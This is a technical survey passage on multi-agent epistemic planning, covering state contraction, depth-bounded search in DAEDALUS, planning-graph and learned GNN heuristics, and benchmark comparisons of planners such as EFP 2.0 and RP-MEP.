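In *Epistemic Planning*, a tutorial at the main conference on automated planning, Burigana (2025) lists the difficulties of searching over possible-worlds models. A single update can make a model exponentially larger, there can be infinitely many states, and checking whether the planner has already visited a state takes a lot of computation. A private action with two events can double the number of worlds, and 20 such doublings would turn a model with two worlds into one with about two million. Fabiano wrote in 2019 that planning with belief and common knowledge in full was feasible only for very short plans.

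Bisimulation contraction removes the part of this growth that carries no information. Suppose p is true, and Ann and Cara know whether p is true but Bob does not. Bob sees Cara whisper something to Ann, which might be p or an irrelevant remark. Cara whispers p only if it is true, and in this case she does whisper it. The product update gives three worlds.

| World | p | Whispered | Ann's arrows lead to | Cara's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
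|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | true | p | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | true | irrelevant remark | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | false | irrelevant remark | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The model does not include the whisper as a fact, so worlds 1 and 2 could differ only in what the agents believe. The usual algorithm, partition refinement, checks for such a difference as follows.

1. It groups worlds with the same facts. Worlds 1 and 2 form group A, and world 3 forms group B.
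2. It checks whether the arrows of the worlds in a group lead to the same groups. From both world 1 and world 2, Ann's and Cara's arrows lead to A, and Bob's lead to A and B.
3. If two worlds in a group differed here, the algorithm would split the group and repeat the check. Nothing differs, so it stops and merges each group into one world.

The result has two worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false, and is the same as the model before the whisper. Ann has learned nothing, and Bob still does not know whether p is true. Contraction is safe because two states satisfy the same formulas exactly when they are bisimilar, meaning that their arrows can be matched as in step 2. The product update preserves this relation, so it makes no difference whether the planner contracts a state before or after applying the next action.

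The planner should now discard the state, because it has already visited it. But a program gives each world a name, and the same graph can appear with different names, so a planner that has visited 100,000 states might have to compare each new state with all of them. Burigana describes a solution by Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, which numbers the groups during partition refinement based only on their content. Each group has a signature, consisting of its facts and, for each agent, the numbers of the groups that agent's arrows lead to. In the example, the signature of A is "p; Ann: A; Cara: A; Bob: A, B". Two equivalent states then have identical contractions, so the planner can look up a new state in a table.

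Contraction cannot merge worlds that differ in any belief, however deeply nested, so models like the one for the coordinated attack problem still grow.

### EFP 2.0 and possibilities

EFP 2.0, released by Fabiano and colleagues in 2020, contains two breadth-first searches. One stores ordinary possible-worlds models, contracts them and checks for states it has already visited. The other stores possibilities. A possibility consists of the facts that are true in a situation and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that the agent considers open. The initial Grapevine model, for example, has these two possibilities:

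- u: p is true. Ann: {u, v}. Bob: {u, v}. Cara: {u}.
- v: p is false. Ann: {u, v}. Bob: {u, v}. Cara: {v}.

The definition is circular, since u is a member of Ann's set inside u. Ordinary set theory doesn't allow this, but possibilities are defined in non-well-founded set theory, where sets can contain themselves. Two possibilities with the same facts and matching sets are the same object, so worlds 1 and 2 in the whisper example describe a single possibility. One reason Fabiano gives for using possibilities is this more accurate notion of when two states are equal.

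Possibilities also make it easy to reuse parts of earlier states. When Cara privately tells Ann p, Bob still considers exactly u and v open, so the planner creates only one new possibility:

- w: p is true. Ann: {w}. Bob: {u, v}. Cara: {w}.

When Cara then privately tells Bob, Ann thinks that the situation is still w, so the planner can reuse all three old possibilities.

| After | Worlds in the model | Possibilities the planner has to add |
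|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Cara privately tells Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Cara privately tells Bob | 5 | 2 |

A planner that stored the three models separately would need ten worlds, but with reuse it needs only five possibilities. The saving is largest for private actions, which leave the oblivious agents' beliefs unchanged. However, possibilities do not reduce the number of different situations that a state has to represent, which is still five in the final state.

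Burigana reports that EFP 2.0 improved on the original EFP, especially in the version with possibilities. EFP 2.0 still handles only the action types of mA*. DELPHIC (2023) removes this restriction by defining all of DEL, including arbitrary event models, in terms of possibilities. According to the project page *DAEDALUS*, the DELPHIC planner is written in answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a general solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. The planner generalises the earlier PLATO, which was limited to mA*. In tests with otherwise similar programs, DELPHIC outperformed a planner that used ordinary possible-worlds models.

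### Agreement up to a limited depth

Full contraction preserves beliefs at every depth, even though a goal may only involve beliefs up to depth 2. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2025) limits the depth to which the planner has to represent beliefs correctly.

Two states agree up to depth b if they satisfy the same formulas of depth b or less. An equivalent definition in terms of the graphs allows a program to check this:

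- Two worlds agree up to depth 0 if the same facts are true in both.
- Two worlds agree up to depth b + 1 if the same facts are true in both and, for every agent, each world that the agent's arrows lead to from one of them agrees up to depth b with some world that the agent's arrows lead to from the other.

Two states agree up to a given depth if their actual worlds do. Suppose the same facts hold in two states, and Ann and Bob have the same beliefs about those facts in both, but Ann believes that Bob believes q in only one of them. The states agree up to depth 1 but not up to depth 2.

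Bolander and colleagues use a puzzle that shows how much a depth limit can shrink a model. Ann and Bob each receive one of two consecutive numbers between 0 and N. They know this, but each sees only their own number. Suppose N is 100, Ann has 50 and Bob has 51. Ann considers it possible that Bob has 49, in which case he would consider it possible that Ann has 48, and so on. The model is a chain of 100 worlds, and full contraction cannot remove any of them because no two have the same numbers. But a formula of depth 2 can depend only on the five worlds that are at most two arrows away from the actual one.

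### The smallest model for a given depth

An obvious way to shrink a model to depth b, used by earlier researchers, is to merge all worlds that agree up to depth b. The result is not always as small as possible. For example, when b = 3, the model might be a chain of four worlds with the same facts, where Ann has one arrow from each world to the next and none from the last. No two of these worlds agree up to depth 3, because each is a different number of steps from the end, so this method keeps all four. Yet a single world with the same facts and an arrow to itself agrees with the first world of the chain up to depth 3, because only a formula of depth 4 or more can express, at the first world, that the chain ends.

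Bolander and Burigana solved this in 2024 with the *rooted contraction*, which takes into account how far each world is from the actual one. Reaching a world d arrows away uses up d levels of nesting, so only beliefs up to depth b − d, the world's bound, matter there. World w can stand in for world v if w's bound is at least as high as v's and the two worlds agree up to v's bound.

1. Delete all worlds that are more than b arrows away from the actual one.
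2. Delete every world for which a world with a higher bound can stand in, and merge worlds with the same bound that can stand in for each other.
3. Let each remaining arrow from a world with bound k lead to a remaining world that agrees with the original target up to depth k − 1. Delete the arrows from worlds with bound 0, since no formula needs them.

In the chain, the first world has bound 3 and can stand in for the other three. The arrow to the second world becomes a loop on the first, which gives the single-world model. Bolander and colleagues restate the theorem that a rooted contraction is always a smallest state that agrees with the original up to depth b.

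However, step 3 may leave a choice between several suitable targets. If a program chooses by world name, two equivalent states can have different contractions, and the planner will not recognise them as duplicates. The *canonical contraction* avoids this by identifying each world by its signature instead of its name. At depth 0, the signature is the list of true facts. At depth h + 1, it also contains, for each agent, the set of depth-h signatures of the worlds that the agent's arrows lead to.

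For example, world u in the initial Grapevine model has the depth-0 signature "p", and v has the signature "no facts". The depth-1 signature of u is "p; Ann: {p, no facts}; Bob: {p, no facts}; Cara: {p}". Two worlds have the same signature at depth h exactly when they agree up to depth h. When several targets are possible, the contraction uses the one whose signature comes first in a fixed order. Bolander and colleagues prove that states that agree up to depth b have identical canonical contractions, so a lookup is again enough to check for duplicates.

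### Raising the limit until a plan appears

The required value of b isn't known in advance, so the planner starts with the goal's depth, the smallest value at which it can test the goal, and increases b by one each time the search fails.

1. Contract the initial state to depth b and put it in the queue, together with its remaining depth, which is b.
2. Take the next state from the queue. If the goal is true there, return the plan that led to it.
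3. For each possible action whose preconditions and effects mention beliefs no deeper than the remaining depth, apply the product update.
4. Subtract the depth of the action's preconditions and effects from the remaining depth. If the result is less than the depth of the goal, discard the new state.
5. Otherwise contract the new state to its remaining depth and add it to the queue unless the planner has already visited it.

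The subtraction in step 4 is needed because a contracted state only approximates the true state. Suppose the two agree up to depth 4, and an action is possible only if Cara believes p. Checking this condition in a world two arrows away is a question of depth 3, which the planner can answer correctly. In a world four arrows away, the question has depth 5, so the answer may be wrong. After the action, the two states are therefore certain to agree only up to depth 3. Actions whose preconditions and effects mention only plain facts do not reduce the depth of agreement.

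Sometimes the contraction loses no information because the smaller model is equivalent to the original at every depth. The planner marks such states as exact. Updating an exact state gives a result that is correct at every depth, so the planner does not subtract anything. It can also reuse exact states when it raises b.

The search is sound, meaning that every plan it returns solves the original problem. The remaining depth never falls below the depth of the goal, so the planner always evaluates the goal correctly.

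If a plan with u steps exists, the search finds a plan when b = c·u + o, where o is the depth of the goal and c is the greatest depth in any action's preconditions or effects. In Grapevine, agents share only secrets they believe, so c = 1. For a goal of depth 2 that takes eight steps, b = 10 is therefore always enough, and a lower value may be enough if some states are exact or some steps only involve walking. If the problem has no plan, the planner may raise b forever. No algorithm can avoid this for every problem, because plan existence is undecidable.

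If all preconditions and effects are plain, c is 0, and one search with b = o determines whether a plan exists. This is another proof that planning with plain preconditions is decidable, and it gives the same tower of o + 1 exponentials as before.

### How large the search can become

For a fixed b, the search runs in (b + 1)-EXPTIME, meaning its running time is at most a tower of b + 1 exponentials. This bound comes from the number of possible signatures, because the planner visits at most one state for each. With m facts, there are 2ᵐ signatures of depth 0. A signature of depth h also contains, for each of the n agents, a subset of the signatures of depth h − 1. If there are S signatures of depth h − 1, there are 2 to the power m + n·S signatures of depth h.

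The table applies this to one fact and two agents, and gives the number of combinations of RP-MEP's fluents for comparison. Many of the combinations are contradictory, so both columns are upper limits.

| Depth | Possible signatures | RP-MEP fluents | Combinations of fluents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 | 2⁴², or about 4 × 10¹² |
| 3 | 2 to the power 2⁶⁶ + 1 | 170 | 2¹⁷⁰, or about 10⁵¹ |

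At depth 3, the limit for possible-worlds models is far higher than for RP-MEP, because the models can also represent every disjunction of beliefs. In practice, a search visits only a tiny part of either space, but the limit does show that a low b alone cannot guarantee a fast search.

Bolander and colleagues also show that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that solving time grows only polynomially with problem size if the number of agents, the number of facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the actions and the length of the plan all stay fixed. Earlier results on checking a given plan imply that fixing only some of these is not enough.

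### Results for DAEDALUS

Bolander, Burigana and Montali implemented the search in the planner DAEDALUS and compared it with EFP 2.0. Burigana's tutorial reports how many problems each search timed out on, along with tests of simpler versions of the algorithm.

| Bounded search compared with | Problem families | Time-outs, other search | Time-outs, bounded search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFP 2.0 | 6 | 125 | 31 |
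| Breadth-first search with full contraction | 9 | 104 | 44 |
| Bounded search that does not use exact states | 9 | 52 | 44 |
| Bounded search with rooted contractions | 9 | 170 | 44 |

The six families in the comparison with EFP 2.0 include Grapevine, Selective Communication, gossip and the coin in the box. The other comparisons add the active muddy child, consecutive numbers and a problem about eavesdropping. Burigana doesn't give the total number of problems, so the results show which search solved more but not what share each solved.

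EFP 2.0 and DAEDALUS are separate programs, so part of the difference between them may come from how well each is written. The comparison with breadth-first search is better evidence that limiting the depth helps, because both searches use full contraction and the duplicate check and differ mainly in the depth limit. The limit reduced time-outs from 104 to 44.

The canonical contraction made an even larger difference. With rooted contractions, which are just as small, the bounded search timed out on 170 problems, more than the unbounded breadth-first search did. Small states therefore help only if the planner can also quickly recognise the ones it has already seen.

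Researchers will also be able to test these planners on a shared set of problems. The International Epistemic Planning Competition, a new track of the 2026 planning competition, gives entrants a basic breadth-first DEL planner to build on. Planners that use other methods can enter, but a validator that follows the rules of DEL checks everyone's plans.

### A limit in the search and a limit in the translation

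RP-MEP and DAEDALUS both limit the depth of belief, but the limits work differently.

**Effect of a higher limit.** In RP-MEP, a higher limit makes the whole translation larger before the search begins. In DAEDALUS, it adds work only in states that have more detail to represent. For example, with five agents and one secret that only its owner knows, the initial model has two worlds whatever the limit.

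In RP-MEP, the modeller chooses the limit and must recompile the problem to change it. DAEDALUS raises the limit automatically and stops at the lowest one at which it finds a plan. That plan may not be the shortest. Bolander and colleagues note that a planner with a low limit may find a longer solution that requires less reasoning about other agents.

RP-MEP bans "or", so it rejects one of the correct plans for the envelope problem at any depth. DAEDALUS can represent Bob's belief that Alice knows the answer, and the goal has only depth 2. But unlike EFP, DAEDALUS has no operator for common knowledge. A contraction to a finite depth cannot preserve common knowledge in general, because common knowledge has no finite depth.

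Feng and Lakemeyer limit the reasoning of the agents in the problem, so the limit changes which plans are correct. In DAEDALUS, the agents reason without limit, but the planner's representation of them is incomplete. The planner returns a plan only when that representation is accurate enough to show that the plan works.

### Describing worlds with formulas

All these planners store each world or possibility separately, so their models become very large when agents are uncertain about many independent facts. If 30 agents each know only their own secret, the model has 2³⁰ worlds, or about a billion, and contraction cannot merge any of them because no two worlds have the same facts.

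A symbolic representation describes the set of worlds with a formula. For the 30 secrets, it needs 30 true-or-false variables, a formula that excludes no worlds, and a list of which variables each agent sees. An agent cannot distinguish worlds that agree on the variables it sees. If somebody announces that at least one secret is true, the program adds this statement to the formula instead of searching a billion worlds to delete the one where every secret is false.

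Private actions make the representation more complicated. In the five-world Grapevine model, p is true in four worlds, so the program needs at least two extra variables to distinguish those four, such as "Cara has told Ann" and "Cara has told Bob". A list of visible variables is also not enough for false beliefs, because the actual world may not be among those the agent considers possible. The program then needs a formula for each agent that describes which pairs of worlds the agent's arrows connect, and these formulas can become very long.

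Model checkers such as SMCDEL, which test whether a formula is true in a given model, already use symbolic methods for DEL. Fabiano named symbolic states as an aim for epistemic planning in 2019 and noted that they would also need a new way of computing updates. In November 2025, Burigana still listed them among untried ideas. A planner has to do more than a model checker, since it applies thousands of different actions and has to recognise when two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The extra variables used for private actions can give equivalent states different formulas, so a symbolic planner would need its own form of contraction.

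## What guides the search when classical heuristics no longer apply?

A compact state reduces the computation needed for each search step, but the planner still has to choose which state to explore next. Breadth-first search does not estimate which states are promising, and with 40 actions there can be up to 40⁶, or about four billion, sequences of six steps. RP-MEP can leave this choice to a classical planner, because its translated problems consist of plain facts and the usual heuristics apply to them. Planners that search over possible-worlds models, formulas or external functions need their own heuristics or must search blindly.

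### A classical heuristic on three actions

Suppose Bolander's father is at home and knows which office has the parcel. His goal is to be at home with the parcel, and he has three actions.

| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | at home | at office | at home |
| Collect the parcel | at office | has parcel | – |
| Go home | at office | at home | at office |

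The heuristic ignores the last column, so facts accumulate in layers. Layer 0 contains "at home", layer 1 adds "at office", and layer 2 adds "has parcel". Since "at home" never disappears, both goal facts are present in layer 2. The planner can use the higher of their two layer numbers, or their sum, as its estimate. It repeats the calculation in each state it reaches.

| State | Steps really needed | Highest layer | Sum of layers |
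|---|---|---|---|
| At home, no parcel | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| At the office, no parcel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| At the office with the parcel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At home with the parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are rough, but they fall as the father gets closer to the goal. The highest layer never exceeds the true distance, but the sum can, because one action may achieve several goal facts at once.

RP-MEP's fluents work in the same way, but a heuristic that ignores deletions misses the steps needed to keep a secret. In the running example, the goal is for Ann to believe p while Bob believes that she does not. Bob starts with the required belief, but Cara's announcement would delete it if he heard it. The heuristic ignores this deletion and estimates one step, although Bob has to leave the room before the announcement.

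### Why a graph of worlds has no deletions to ignore

The method works because an extra fact in a classical state never hurts if preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. Possible-worlds models lack this property. Ann learns p when an update removes the worlds where p is false from those she considers possible. If the planner ignored removals, she would never learn anything. If it ignored additions, Bob could not keep an outdated belief while Ann learns p, because the model needs extra worlds to represent what he believes. A useful simplification has to make every goal easier to reach, and neither rule does.

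External functions cause a different problem, since they hide from the planner which actions might change what Ann knows.

### Epistemic planning graphs

Le and colleagues' planner PG-EFP fills the layers with small, incomplete possible-worlds models instead of formulas, because one action can make infinitely many formulas true. Layer 0 contains the initial model. For each action that might be possible, the next layer gains a model of only the facts that the action concerns. Opening the box in the coin puzzle, for instance, adds a model that leaves out the coin and the key and has two worlds, one where the box is open and one where it is closed. Agents who see it open have an arrow from each world to itself, while agents who are not looking have an arrow from each world to the closed one.

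Each layer keeps all earlier models. A plain condition counts as possible if every fact in it holds in some model of the layer. The planner checks what an agent knows by following that agent's arrows in all the models.

In the coin puzzle, opening the box and signalling to Bob both take effect in layer 1, and peeking takes effect in layer 2. "Ann knows which side is up" and "Bob knows that she knows" therefore become possible in layer 2. PG-EFP adds these layer numbers and gets a score of 4. Le and colleagues state that no plan can achieve a condition in fewer steps than its layer number, but the sum can exceed the number of steps needed. Here, signalling, opening and peeking achieve both conditions in three steps. Le and colleagues used the sum because taking the highest layer number generally worked worse.

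Their tests show large gains on longer plans. In the box problems below, agents walk along a corridor, look for boxes and tell each other what they find. The logistics problem involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

| Problem | Shortest plan | Time (s), EFP without a heuristic | Time (s), PG-EFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 boxes, 3 rooms | 2 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 2 agents, 2 boxes, 3 rooms | 6 | 278.6 | 4.3 |
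| 3 agents, 3 boxes, 3 rooms | 6 | over 25 minutes | 3 |
| Logistics | 4 | 75.1 | 27.9 |
| Logistics | 30 | over 25 minutes | 1,355.6 |
| Selective Communication, 7 agents | 5 | 0.22 | over 25 minutes |

PG-EFP's plan for the longer logistics problem had 31 steps instead of 30. The heuristic can also show that a goal is unreachable. In a coin problem without a solution, the layers stopped growing before the goal appeared, and PG-EFP finished in 0.43 seconds, while EFP searched until the time limit.

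The failures in Selective Communication occurred on goals that require some agent not to know something, apparently because of how the layers are defined. Once "Bob knows p" becomes possible in a layer, "Bob does not know p" no longer counts as possible, although the method depends on whatever is possible in one layer staying possible in later ones. PG-EFP also requires a separate version of an action for each set of agents who might observe it. For Grapevine, this made the input so large that Le and colleagues could not run the planner.

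### H-EFP: formulas that matter to the problem

*H-EFP* (Fabiano, Platt and colleagues, 2024) returns to layers of formulas and keeps them finite by allowing only formulas that occur in the problem's description, such as its goals and preconditions, and the parts of those formulas. An action adds every such formula that it could make true, assuming that everyone who might be watching is watching. Once added, a formula stays in all later layers, so this is a version of ignoring deletions. A goal such as "Bob does not know p" is now an ordinary entry, which removes the obstacle that stopped PG-EFP. But if that goal is true at the start, it stays in every layer, so the planner cannot tell from the graph that an action would reveal p to Bob.

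Fabiano and colleagues prove that the layer of the graph in which a formula first appears is a lower bound on the number of steps needed to achieve it. The proof assumes that actions have only direct effects. If an agent finds Room 1 empty and infers that the box must be in Room 3, that inference is an indirect effect. The graph does not include such effects, so the estimate could be too high.

The planner H-EFP combines breadth-first search with five heuristics. The table describes them and gives the results for a box problem with two agents, 40 actions and a shortest plan of six steps.

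| Search | Score of a state | States explored | Time (s) | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | none | 1,611 | 37.2 | 6 |
| SUB | number of goal conditions already true | 15 | 0.31 | 7 |
| C_PG | sum over the true formulas, weighted by how close to the goal each appears in a graph built once | – | over 2 minutes | – |
| S_PG | the same, with a new graph for each state | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |
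| L_PG | number of layers up to the goal in a new graph for each state | 23 | 2.79 | 8 |
| e-A* | L_PG plus the number of steps taken so far | 151 | 27.7 | 6 |

Only e-A* is designed to return shortest plans. It explored less than a tenth as many states as breadth-first search but still took three quarters as long, because it builds a planning graph for each state. SUB needs no graph and was the fastest heuristic in most tests. When the shortest plan had seven steps, SUB found a nine-step plan in 0.44 seconds, while breadth-first search and e-A* both took more than two minutes.

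No heuristic was best on every problem. SUB failed on a six-step coin problem that S_PG solved in 0.38 seconds. H-EFP therefore runs several searches, including breadth-first search so that it does not miss a plan, and takes the result of the fastest. That plan can be longer than necessary. In one box problem with three agents, H-EFP returned a 43-step plan when 7 steps would have been enough.

Heuristics also help little when the formulas, rather than the number of states, make the search slow. In the assembly-line problem, breadth-first search explores only 14 states whatever the nesting depth, and SUB explores 10. At depth 8, breadth-first search took 37 seconds and SUB took 11. At depth 9, every search exceeded two minutes.

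### Two strategies for MEPK

MEPK already had a heuristic that compares each state with the goal. But its plans branch on observations, so the search is not over when one branch reaches the goal. In a problem with two agents, two boxes and four rooms, breadth-first search found its first successful branch after exploring 8 states but needed 626 to complete the plan.

Fang and Lin (2024) observe in *Heuristic Strategies for Accelerating Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* that if the plan succeeds when an agent finds a box, it can usually also succeed when the agent does not. Once one branch succeeds, their *enhancement* strategy goes back along it and prioritizes the opposite outcome of each observation. In the problem above, this reduced the number of states from 626 to 57 and the time from 5.7 to 0.27 seconds.

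The *belief lock* strategy deals with secrets. Suppose Ann and Cara should learn p but Bob should not. Counting satisfied conditions ranks a state where all three know p, which meets two conditions, above a state where nobody knows it, which meets one. Fang and Lin prove that the first state is a dead end if no action or observation in the problem can make Bob stop believing p, and their planner moves it to the back of the queue. The strategy does not suit goals about beliefs that change during the plan, such as where a box is. It also covers only beliefs about plain facts, so it cannot detect that Bob has found out that Ann knows p.

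Fang and Lin built a harder test of 33 problems on which plain breadth-first search needed more than 1,000 states or an hour. Adding the enhancement strategy to MEPK's heuristic search cut the time by more than 80% on 8 of these problems, and adding the belief lock cut the remaining time by more than half on 11. With both strategies, heuristic search explored the fewest states on 29 of the 33.

The card game Hexa is an exception. Its only actions are questions, so a plan has to cover every combination of answers, and finishing one branch early helps little. With five players, the enhancement strategy increased the number of states in breadth-first search from 185 to 270 and nearly doubled the time. But the strategy combined with MEPK's heuristic solved this problem in 3.4 seconds, while the heuristic alone reached the one-hour limit.

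### Searching for novelty

Width-based search measures how new a state is and needs no information about what actions do, which makes it suitable for external functions. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest combination of facts that is true in it but in no earlier state. *Iterated width* is breadth-first search that discards states whose novelty exceeds a limit k. According to *Planning for Novelty* (2021), the number of states is then at most on the order of |F|ᵏ for |F| facts, instead of 2 to the power |F|.

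When the father arrives at the office, "at office" becomes true for the first time, and when he collects the parcel, "has parcel" does too, so both states have novelty 1. When he gets home with the parcel, each fact has been true before, but "at home" and "has parcel" have never been true together, so this goal state has novelty 2. A search with k = 1 discards it, while one with k = 2 finds it.

Best-first width search prefers new states but keeps the others, so it loses no solutions (*Novelty Messages Filtering for Multi Agent Privacy-preserving Planning*, 2019). It also combines novelty with progress. *Approximate Novelty Search* (2021) describes a version that compares each state only with earlier states that have the same number of unmet goal conditions and the same number of relevant facts achieved on the way. A fact that has already appeared in the search can therefore still count as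 new among states closer to the goal.

Hu and colleagues chose this kind of search for planning with perspectives because it needs access only to a state's variables. They report that, on classical problems, it did about as well with external functions as with ordinary action descriptions.

Whether a change in belief makes a state new depends on which variables the planner uses. Their 2019 planner has an extra variable for each goal formula, so a state in which Ann learns something the goal requires her to know counts as new. Without these variables, a change in belief that left the physical state unchanged, as in the coin example, would not make the state new.

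### Learning the distance from examples

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2026) train a graph neural network on examples to learn the heuristic. This kind of network takes a graph as input, so it suits possible-worlds models, which are graphs. Their planner, *deep*, is a new implementation of EFP.

To generate training examples, the planner follows sequences of actions up to a fixed depth on a few small problems. When it reaches a goal state, it works backwards and labels each state along the path with its distance to the nearest goal. It drops states from which it found no goal. With 10 actions and 25 steps there are 10²⁵ sequences, too many to search in full, so the planner skips branches at random, shuffles the order of the actions and stops at a maximum number of states. Each remaining state is a separate example,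 and one run can produce tens of thousands. Short distances are much more common than long ones, so no single distance may make up more than half of the examples.

**Encoding the worlds.** The network needs a number or a string of bits for each world. Briglia and colleagues compared three encodings.

| Encoding | What identifies a world | Drawback | Problems solved (of 79) | Typical states explored | Typical time (s) |
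|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | order in which the planner met it | changes from run to run | 74 | 87 | 2.4 |
| Hash | number computed from its facts | similar worlds get unrelated numbers | 75 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Bitmask | one bit for each fact | larger input, needs more data | 75 | 55 | 1.1 |

The hash and bitmask encodings also assign numbers to worlds that have the same facts, such as the four worlds of the Grapevine model in which p is true. The typical values are averages over the middle half of the problems that all three encodings solved, which limits the influence of extreme cases. Briglia and colleagues chose the hash encoding on this basis, but the ordinary averages in the extended version of their paper show that it explored more states than the bitmask encoding, 1,346 compared with 937. Most of the difference comes from one problem, on which the hash encoding explored 33,837 states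 and the bitmask encoding 163. The evidence for the hash encoding is therefore weaker than it appears in the table.

A network given only states learns the distance to the goals it was trained on. Briglia and colleagues therefore add the goal to the graph that encodes the state, as a tree with a node for each belief operator and connective. Each agent has the same number in the goal and the state, so the network can connect "Bob believes" in the goal with Bob's arrows in the state. They don't represent the goal as a possible-worlds model, because infinitely many models satisfy it and using a few of them as examples would bias the network towards similar states.

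Each world starts with a list of numbers derived from its code. In each of two rounds, the network updates each world's list using its neighbours' lists and the agent labels on the arrows between them. It then averages the lists of all worlds and goal nodes and turns the result into a predicted distance.

When the planner always explored the state with the lowest predicted distance to the goal, it solved only 49 of the 79 problems. It often followed a wrong prediction for hundreds of steps. In one Selective Communication problem with an eight-step solution, it returned a plan with 1,098 steps. Adding the number of steps taken so far to the prediction discourages long detours, and with this change the planner solved 75 problems. A*, a standard search algorithm, uses the same kind of sum and finds shortest plans if its estimates are never too high. A trained network cannot guarantee this, so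 its plans may be longer than necessary.

### What the learned heuristic gains

Briglia and colleagues first trained a separate network for each family of problems and tested it on other problems from the same family, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The table gives typical values, calculated as before.

| Problem family | Solved, learned | Solved, breadth-first | States, learned | States, breadth-first | Time (s), learned | Time (s), breadth-first |
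|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Boxes in a corridor | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Coin in the box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Selective Communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same, with useless actions added | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 | 38.1 | 42.1 |
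| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

With the network, the search typically explored about a quarter as many states, but it solved two fewer problems and saved no time overall. Its plans were also slightly longer, typically seven steps instead of six. Briglia and colleagues attribute the weak result in Grapevine to how few action sequences reach the goal, since even a small error can then lead the search away from all of them.

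They then trained one network on two families, the box problems and Grapevine, and tested it on all the families. It solved 55 of 59 problems, the same number as breadth-first search. It typically explored 288 states, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, but took 4.1 seconds instead of 1.4. Its training carried over to unfamiliar problems, but the advantage was much smaller than with a separate network for each family.

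Predictions take up most of the search time. Briglia and colleagues estimate that breadth-first search spends 3.6 milliseconds on each state and that a prediction adds another 10.7. The program evaluates one state at a time, and they calculate that processing 32 together would reduce the typical time from 4.1 to 1.1 seconds. Even if predictions took no time, 288 states at 3.6 milliseconds each would take 1.0 second, about a quarter less than breadth-first search takes. A larger gain on unfamiliar problems would require better predictions from the network.

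Training also takes time. For one network, generating the examples took about 15 minutes, preparing them took between 15 minutes and 2 hours, and training took between 10 minutes and 3 hours. This is only worthwhile if a user has many similar problems to solve.

A third test, on 75 problems, compared H-EFP's heuristics with the network trained on two families. The network solved 64, S_PG 62, SUB 58, L_PG 54 and C_PG 37. The extended version shows that breadth-first search also solved 64. On the problems that the network, breadth-first search and SUB all solved, SUB, which counts the goal conditions that are already true, typically explored 8 states, compared with 77 for the network and 89 for breadth-first search.

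The methods fail on different problems. SUB found a five-step plan for a Grapevine problem with five agents after 6 states, while the other two methods ran out of time. In a Selective Communication problem, SUB ran out of time, although breadth-first search needed only 21 states and 19 milliseconds. Goals in that family often require keeping a fact from some agents, and counting conditions can mislead the search in such cases. Briglia and colleagues therefore suggest running the learned heuristic alongside the older ones. *deep* already has an option for this, but they do not report results for the combination.

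## How do the planners compare on the same problems?

Few published tests run two epistemic planners on the same problem. The times in the previous sections come from different computers and different versions of the same story. In Muise and colleagues' Grapevine, for example, listeners keep a belief they already have, while in Hu and colleagues' belief version they adopt whatever they heard last. Two times reported for "Grapevine" may therefore be for different tasks.

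### One action in four languages

Burigana and Fabiano give two reasons for the lack of comparisons. Each planner accepts a different fragment of dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), or a formalism outside it, and most planners have their own input language. A modeller therefore has to rewrite the same action, such as Cara telling a secret to everyone in her room, for each planner.

- **RP-MEP:** one effect per listener, and a condition under which an agent notices the action. The compiler derives the nested beliefs.
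- **EFP:** a statement that the action announces the secret, and statements about who observes it. The planner builds the event model.
- **MEPK:** the effects as belief formulas, including the nested beliefs.
- **Perspectives:** a program that works out who has heard what.

The planners differ in more than notation. In the Corridor problems, listeners believe whatever they hear, even if it contradicts what they believed before. EFP 2.0 cannot run these problems because it allows false announcements only if they do not override a listener's existing belief. Of Muise and colleagues' three main problem families, only Grapevine fits EFP 2.0's rules.

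The original EFP could not run any of the three. Le and colleagues say it can plan for goals about both knowledge and belief, but Muise and colleagues, who consulted its developers, report that the program handles only nested knowledge. Agents in it therefore cannot spread false information, although its action language allows incorrect beliefs.

### RP-MEP against EFP 2.0

Muise and colleagues compared RP-MEP and EFP 2.0 on six Grapevine problems with four agents, allowing an hour and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. Francesco Fabiano, the lead author of EFP 2.0, helped run the test. The team also ran EFP 2.0 on simplified problems, with all facts irrelevant to the goal removed by hand.

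| Depth | Goal conditions | Plan length, RP-MEP | Time (s), RP-MEP | Time (s), EFP 2.0 | Time (s), EFP 2.0, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 39.4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.47 | 2,698.3 | 100.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.46 | over 1 hour | – |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9.28 | 48.4 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9.26 | 3,413.0 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 27 | 9.76 | over 1 hour | – |

EFP 2.0's plans were equally long at depth 1 and one step shorter at depth 2, where RP-MEP's encoding adds a start-up action.

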